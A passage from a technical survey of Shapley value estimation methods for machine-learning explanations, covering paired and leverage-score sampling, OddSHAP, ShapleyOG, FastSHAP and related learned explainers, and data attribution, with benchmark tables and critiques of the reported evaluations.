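But pairing halves the number of independent draws from a fixed number of evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing never increases the large-sample variance, but they counted a pair as one draw although it takes two evaluations. Let $O$ and $E$ be weighted averages of the squared odd and even parts that remain after subtracting the Shapley values' additive fit. For equal numbers of evaluations, their formulas imply a variance proportional to $O+E$ without pairing and $2O$ with it. Pairing therefore helps when $E$ is larger than $O$, and can hurt otherwise. In the two-player game, $O$ is 0 and $E$ is 4, which is the best possible case for pairing. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues also warn that pairing is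 not guaranteed to help, though it did on every dataset in their comparison at 10,000 evaluations.

Pairing also benefits permutation sampling, where it means running each random order of features forwards and backwards. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single such pair gives exact Shapley values for games with interactions of at most two players. It also gives exact values for players who interact only in pairs among themselves, even if other players have more complicated interactions. Paired KernelSHAP lacks this property, but it had the lower variance in a ten-player example once they accounted for the number of evaluations.

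### Changing which coalitions to sample

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, kept the regression and the pairing but changed the probability of drawing each coalition. KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, a plausible choice with no deeper justification. Leverage SHAP uses leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single row of data can influence a regression. Calculating them normally requires going through all $2^d$ rows, but Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition $S$ in this regression is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. Leverage SHAP therefore picks a coalition size uniformly at random, picks a random coalition of that size, and reweights the regression to correct for the new probabilities. With ten features, it draws each size 11% of the time, whereas KernelSHAP draws a one-feature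 coalition about 20% of the time and a five-feature coalition 7% of the time.

With this change, on the order of $d\log(d/\delta)+d/(\epsilon\delta)$ evaluations guarantee a regression error within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This also bounds the error in the Shapley values, but the bound is looser for games that an additive function approximates poorly. KernelSHAP had no such guarantee when Musco and Witter first submitted their work, but they note that Tyler Chen and others have since proved one.

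By then, pairing was common in practice. The version of KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library pairs its coalitions and, when the sampling budget is large enough, also evaluates every coalition of a given size. Pairing is a form of antithetic sampling, an established technique in simulation, so the library may not have taken the idea from Covert and Lee. On average, Leverage SHAP had half the error of the library's version across eight datasets, excluding cases where both were exact.

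Musco and Witter's tests also separate the effect of pairing from that of leverage scores. The table gives the mean squared error, relative to the size of the true Shapley values, with ten evaluations per feature on a dataset about crime in US communities.

| Sampling probabilities | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.118 | 0.026 |
| Leverage scores | 0.067 | 0.014 |

Pairing cuts the error by a factor of more than four in both rows, while leverage scores cut it by a factor of about 1.8 in both columns. Across experiments with different sample sizes, pairing reduced Leverage SHAP's error roughly fourfold or more. Pairing, Covert and Lee's simpler change, therefore accounts for more of the improvement than leverage scores, which come with the guarantee.

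### Fitting more than a sum

Paired sampling already accounts for interactions between two features, so a richer regression can improve on it only by including interactions among three or more. PolySHAP's third-order fit improved accuracy on several small problems, but the number of possible triples grows too fast to include them all in large ones. With 60 features or more, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco could include only a few triples, and the gains were modest.

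In 2025, Teal Witter and others introduced RegressionMSR, which fits decision trees to the sampled coalitions as a surrogate, calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then uses the samples again to correct for what the trees missed. Without the correction, the estimates could converge to the wrong values no matter how many coalitions one evaluated.

OddSHAP, the estimator that accompanies the proof about odd and even parts, combines the two approaches. It also begins by fitting trees to paired samples, but only to identify which interactions matter. It then runs a regression with those interactions, representing each group of features $T$ by the function $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$. This function is odd if $T$ has an odd number of members and even otherwise, so OddSHAP can leave out the even ones. By default, it allows about one coefficient for every ten evaluations. If the budget is too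 small for that, it returns the Shapley values of the trees.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested the estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 players, explaining 30 predictions in each. With about 100 evaluations per player, the average ranks by error were:

| Estimator | Average rank |
|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.25 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 |
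| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 7.75 |

OddSHAP came first on all four games with 60 or more players and second on the other four. On the largest game, its squared error was about a sixth of Leverage SHAP's. But six of the eight games explain tree-based models, which may favour estimators that use trees. The PolySHAP paper raised this point about RegressionMSR, and it applies to OddSHAP too. RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on the two games that explain neural networks.

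These benchmarks measure the distance to the exact Shapley values of a value function the researchers chose beforehand, so they can't show whether that function was the right one. In the copied-feature example, paired KernelSHAP needs only one pair of coalitions to return the exact answer under either removal rule, even though the two answers differ. Musco and Witter state that their method works the same way whichever definition one uses. A better estimator doesn't help settle the dispute over removal, but it does make two explanations less likely to differ merely because of sampling noise.

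### Choosing coalitions as the results come in

All of these estimators fix their sampling scheme before evaluating any coalitions. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the values already observed to choose which coalitions to evaluate next. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each coalition's value and quantifies the uncertainty of that prediction. At each step, ShapleyOG evaluates the candidate pair with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values.

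An earlier method, ShaplEIG, reduced the number of evaluations needed by choosing them adaptively, but a single run could take up to 23 hours. ShapleyOG keeps the pairing and models only the odd part. Rundel and colleagues proved that, when the model's settings are fixed, this loses no information about the Shapley values and halves the number of observations the model must process. ShapleyOG also updates the model's settings less often and uses faster numerical methods. Together, these changes made it 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with similar accuracy on average.

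They compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive estimators on 15 games with 13 to 111 players. It had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, though it came second or third on some games with 20 players or fewer. It sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

Whether ShapleyOG saves time depends on how long one evaluation takes. At 0.01 seconds each, ShapleyOG spent so long choosing coalitions that OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total computing time, as long as a few thousand evaluations were enough. With 8,192 evaluations, choosing the coalitions took about a quarter of an hour on the larger games, roughly as long as the evaluations would take at 0.1 seconds each. Adaptive choice is therefore most useful when each evaluation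 means running a large model or retraining a small one.

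## FastSHAP, later learned explainers and data attribution

### One network for every explanation

The estimators in the previous section must be run from scratch for each new input. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a network that outputs all of an input's Shapley values in one pass. The network learns from the values of individual coalitions, so training it does not require first computing Shapley values for thousands of inputs.

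FastSHAP's first component is a surrogate model like the one in Covert's comparison of 80 methods. An optimal surrogate outputs the average prediction given the known features, so it gives $v(S)$ under conditional removal with a single prediction.

The explainer is a separate network. Each training step draws an input $x$, a class $y$ and a coalition $S$, and compares the worth of $S$ with the total credit $\phi_i$ that the network gives its members:

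$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

FastSHAP's training loss is KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over inputs and classes, with feature subsets sampled using KernelSHAP's probabilities. The exact Shapley values minimise this loss for each input, so a flexible enough network with enough data reaches the minimum only by outputting them.

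The regression also requires the credits to add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$. FastSHAP enforces this by splitting any shortfall equally among the features. In the two-player game from the previous section, the total is 10 and the Shapley values are 4 and 6. If the network outputs 3 and 6, the correction adds 0.5 to each, giving 3.5 and 6.5. The second credit becomes less accurate, but the Euclidean distance from the true values falls from 1 to about 0.71, and Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases this distance. On census data, applying the correction throughout training cut the average error from 0.050 to 0.023. They did not use it in their image experiments.

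They also adopted Covert and Lee's paired sampling, which made the explainer more accurate for the same number of coalitions.

On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, or 250 to 1,000 with pairing. The best sampling method needed 200 to 500. The reported speedups of at least 600 times over KernelSHAP and 200 times over the best alternative come from these figures and exclude training. Sampling is therefore more accurate than FastSHAP when it can use a few thousand evaluations per input.

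FastSHAP saved much more time on images. It explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds, whereas KernelSHAP took 7.6 hours on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 18 hours on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger ones. Training FastSHAP took 11.6 hours on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 hours on Imagenette. Including training, FastSHAP becomes faster than KernelSHAP after about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette.

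Exact Shapley values were impractical to compute for images, so Jethani and colleagues measured how the model's predictions changed when they removed, or kept only, the pixels ranked most important. FastSHAP had the best removal score on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, though on Imagenette it scored only slightly better than GradCAM, a fast gradient-based method (0.51 to 0.52, where lower is better). KernelSHAP was better at finding pixels that suffice for the prediction when it used the same surrogate as FastSHAP, scoring 0.86 to FastSHAP's 0.78 on CIFAR-10.

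### Vision transformers and the size of the error

Vision transformers split an image into patches, typically 196, and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. Blocking all attention to a patch is a direct way to remove it. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that blocking alone works when few patches are missing, but that predictions become unreliable as more are removed. They largely fixed this by fine-tuning the classifier on randomly masked images. They then fine-tuned a second transformer as the explainer, using FastSHAP's loss.

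The result was about as accurate as KernelSHAP run with 120,000 model evaluations per image. It beat ten other explanation methods on most tests. Its lead was largest in explaining classes other than the correct one, where many methods highlight the same patches whatever the class.

Covert, Kim and Lee also proved a bound on the explainer's average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

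Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and $H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$ is about 5.9 for 196 patches. In the two-player game, the corrected credits of 3.5 and 6.5 have an average loss of 4.25, and the exact values have a loss of 4. The bound is therefore $\sqrt{2\times0.25}\approx0.71$, which is exactly the error.

The example also shows why the bound is hard to use. A loss of 4.25 has to be judged against the minimum, which is 4 here but unknown for a real model. The bound is also an average over inputs, so an explainer can satisfy it and still be badly wrong about one patient or one loan application. Covert, Kim and Lee reply, correctly, that no approximation guarantees exact values, but a user of KernelSHAP can estimate the error for a particular input and reduce it by sampling more, neither of which is possible with a single pass through a network. The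 approximation errors in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' case-review study show that the risk of inaccurate explanations is real in practice.

### Training on cheap, noisy answers

FastSHAP's loss is specific to Shapley values. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced it with ordinary regression. They ran a fast, inaccurate estimator once on each input and trained a network to predict the estimates.

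This works because of what squared error rewards. Suppose a feature's true credit is 4 and the estimator returns 3 or 5 with equal probability. A network that predicts $p$ has an average squared error of $(p-4)^2+1$. The 1 comes from the noise and no prediction can change it, so the best choice is still 4. If the estimator is biased and returns 4 or 6, the average error is $(p-5)^2+1$ and the network learns 5, however much data it sees. In general, for an estimate $\tilde a$ of the true value $a$,

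$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p-\tilde a\rVert^2=\lVert p-\mathbb{E}[\tilde a]\rVert^2+\text{the variance of }\tilde a$$

and the minimum is at $a$ only if $\mathbb{E}[\tilde a]=a$. Variance does slow training, and Covert and colleagues prove this for linear models.

In their experiments each input had just one noisy label, so the network averaged across similar inputs. A network that memorised its labels would reproduce the noise. The method therefore depends on similar inputs having similar explanations.

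For a vision transformer on Imagenette, the network's attributions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although its training labels used roughly a tenth as many. With equal total computation, including training, the network was more accurate than running KernelSHAP separately on each image, for datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. Labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator known to be biased, gave poor results, as the theory predicts. FastSHAP was about as accurate as the new method for the same computation, so the new method's advantages are its simplicity and wider range of uses. The method also improved estimates of Banzhaf values and LIME scores, though by less, because the scale of those scores varies more from one input to another.

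### Trouble with text

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, report the clearest failure of FastSHAP. They wanted to explain BERT, a language model, on Yelp restaurant reviews and on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sampling was also unreliable, since two KernelSHAP runs on the same review, with 200 samples each, produced word rankings with an average rank correlation of 0.16. Using 8,000 samples took two minutes per review and raised the correlation only to 0.63.

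FastSHAP had to keep two language models in GPU memory, which left room for only one text at a time, with 32 coalitions. Training was unstable. After an extensive search for workable settings, it took three days, and the resulting rankings correlated with the reference values at only 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. Yang and colleagues trained their own explainer on precomputed Shapley estimates. It reached correlations of 0.61 and 0.42 and took under 50 milliseconds per text.

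They blame the use of 32 coalitions, which they regard as equivalent to learning from a very noisy KernelSHAP. Given the later work on noisy labels, that explanation is incomplete, since noise of this kind should slow learning without changing its target. Processing one text at a time, which makes each training step erratic, may have hurt performance as much. The comparison was also uneven, because each of their Yelp labels took about three minutes to compute. The 5,000 labels they recommend would therefore take more than ten days on one processor, compared with three days for FastSHAP.

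Yang and colleagues also suggest using the learned output as a starting point for permutation sampling, which partly addresses the worry about single inputs. The table gives rank correlations with the reference, which is itself estimated from 25 random orders.

| Random orders sampled | Yelp, sampling alone | Yelp, learned start | MNLI, sampling alone | MNLI, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
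| 0 | – | 0.61 | – | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The learned output has the same weight as one random order, so its influence fades as sampling continues and the estimate converges to the true Shapley values. The published algorithm omits the learned output from the count when dividing by the number of orders, which inflates the scores but doesn't change their ranking. Starting from the learned output is useful for two or three orders, but the benefit is nearly gone by five.

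A learned explainer gives the same answer each time it is run on the same input, but retraining it can change that answer. When Yang and colleagues repeated the training on the same data with different random seeds, the rankings from different runs had a correlation of about 0.76.

### Explainers for changing grids

FastSHAP assumes that every input has the same features, which rules out much physical data. Sensor locations may differ between samples, and so may the resolution of a simulation's grid. Neural operators are networks built for such data. For example, they can predict how a fluid will move from its current state, on any grid the user supplies.

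*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends FastSHAP to neural operators. It keeps FastSHAP's loss, its coalition weights and its correction that makes the credits add up to the right total, but the network outputs a density over space instead of one number per feature. A region's credit is the integral of the density over that region. The theory is based on the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players. Stiller and colleagues prove that this value exists for a smoothed version of their game when the neural operator is smooth.

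One trained explainer then works at every resolution. In a shallow-water simulation with 1,024 grid points, its attributions correlated at 0.92 with a reference that used 300,000 evaluations. With 2,048 evaluations each, KernelSHAP reached a correlation of 0.14 and RegressionMSR, the tree-based estimator from the previous section, reached 0.91.

The stronger competitor is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. It needs no training, and Stiller and colleagues found it about as accurate as OperatorSHAP on most of their problems. Where the two were equally faithful, Integrated Gradients took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long per explanation. It fails completely when the output is a yes-or-no decision, because the gradient is zero, whereas OperatorSHAP still works.

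Training OperatorSHAP takes many model evaluations, so its total matches that of the sampling methods only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the sampling method. Stiller and colleagues concede that few people outside industry need that many explanations before the model changes. They justify the method by pointing to deployed systems that explain every prediction.

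The fast version of GRAIL, the explainer for heartbeats and other time series, handles variable regions in much the same way. Menadjiev and colleagues train a network to assign credit to every time step, then pool the credit within each interval, so the intervals can change without retraining. Stiller and colleagues also mention InstaSHAP, a 2025 extension of FastSHAP whose explainer is a generalized additive model, a sum of simple functions that people can inspect.

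### From features to training examples

The players in a Shapley game can also be training examples. In Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on only the examples in $S$. The scores can reveal mislabelled examples or help set a price for data, but evaluating each coalition requires training a model.

Covert and colleagues also applied stochastic amortization to this problem. They trained a network to predict each training example's value, using rough estimates for the whole dataset as labels. On 10,000 examples from a particle physics experiment, 50 samples per example were enough for the network's predictions to correlate above 0.9 with the reference values. The raw estimates got worse as the dataset grew. With only 250 examples the network helped little, because it had too few noisy labels to learn from.

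They also used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to test a variant that defines values for examples outside the training set. With five samples per image, the network's correlation with the reference was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the raw estimates. The network was nearly as accurate on images it had not seen, so one could train it on part of a large dataset and use it to value the rest. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the method would fail with enough noise, and that it is hard to know in advance how good the labels must be.

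Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, ask which training examples were responsible for a particular prediction. Their explainer takes a test image and a label and outputs a credit for every training example. A coalition's value is the confidence in that label given by a model trained only on that coalition. The rest of the method, including the loss, the coalition weights and the correction, closely follows FastSHAP.

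Because the tests required retraining, Sun and colleagues used only 100 training images, ten from each class. They removed the images with the most credit, retrained the model, and measured the loss on the test image. A higher loss means that the removed images mattered more.

| Method | MNIST, loss after removing 10% | CIFAR-10, loss after removing 10% | Time on CIFAR-10 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
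| Data Shapley | 0.50 | 1.14 | 33,228 |
| FreeShap | 1.06 | 2.25 | 3,173 |
| Fast-DataShapley | 4.01 | 4.52 | 4,324 |
| Fast-DataShapley, one player per class | 5.16 | 6.87 | 259 |

The last row casts doubt on the test. That version treats each class as a single player and divides its credit equally among the ten images, so it gives almost no information about individual examples, yet it still gets the best score. Removing 10% of the data is enough to remove one whole class, and a model trained without a class will do badly on images from it. A method can therefore score well largely by identifying the test image's class. The baselines were also at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues computed the baseline values for accuracy on the whole test set and then applied them to single predictions.

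The time savings are more convincing, at least against Data Shapley, which took nearly eight times as long on CIFAR-10. FreeShap, which uses an approximation to avoid retraining, was faster than the full version of Fast-DataShapley. Fast-DataShapley's explainer also has one output for each training example and class, so it works only with a fixed training set. Covert and colleagues' network avoids this restriction by taking the example as input, but it values an example for the model as a whole and cannot explain a single prediction.

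### One problem or three?

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (January 2025) argued that researchers should treat feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution as one problem. Component attribution gives credit to parts of a model, such as individual neurons. Separate communities developed the three kinds of attribution and described them in different terms, but Zhang and colleagues found that all three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For instance, LIME fits a linear model to the effects of hiding features, Datamodels to the effects of leaving out training examples, and COAR to the effects of disabling components. Shapley values have also spread to all three.

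Zhang and colleagues' proposal draws little directly on *Explaining by Removing*, which they cite as a survey and for the name "removal-based". They don't use its three choices, though these would fit their argument well, since researchers in each field must decide how to remove a player, what behaviour to measure and how to summarise the results. The fields differ most in how they remove a player.

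| Player | How to remove it | Cost of evaluating one coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Input feature | Mask it or replace its value | One or more predictions |
| Training example | Leave it out and retrain | A training run |
| Model component | Disable it or replace its activity | One or more predictions |

Removing a feature takes little compute but is ambiguous, which is why researchers have long disputed whether removal should be marginal or conditional. Removing a training example clearly means training the model without it, but retraining takes much more compute. Nothing has to replace the example, so Covert's argument for conditional removal does not apply. However, the result of retraining also depends on random choices made during training. Removing a model component is ambiguous in the same way as removing a feature, since a neuron has no natural "off" value either.

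Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that retraining takes a lot of computation and point to gradient methods that avoid it. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how the model would change if a training example were removed, but they rely on assumptions, such as convexity, that neural networks violate. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that feature, data and component attribution may all be forms of function approximation. Two of them had helped to show this in 2022 for eight feature attribution methods, but it remains a hypothesis for data and component attribution.

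They discuss the opposing view that the fields have gained from developing separately and should continue to do so. Data attribution, for example, is compared with other ways of selecting training data, and component attribution with other ways of pruning a network. Neither comparison has much to do with explaining a prediction to a user. The learned explainers give narrower support for unification. FastSHAP's loss and training on noisy labels both carried over from features to examples with little change, because neither depends on what the players are. But evaluating a coalition takes more computation when the players are examples, which is why Fast-DataShapley's tests stopped at 100 examples.
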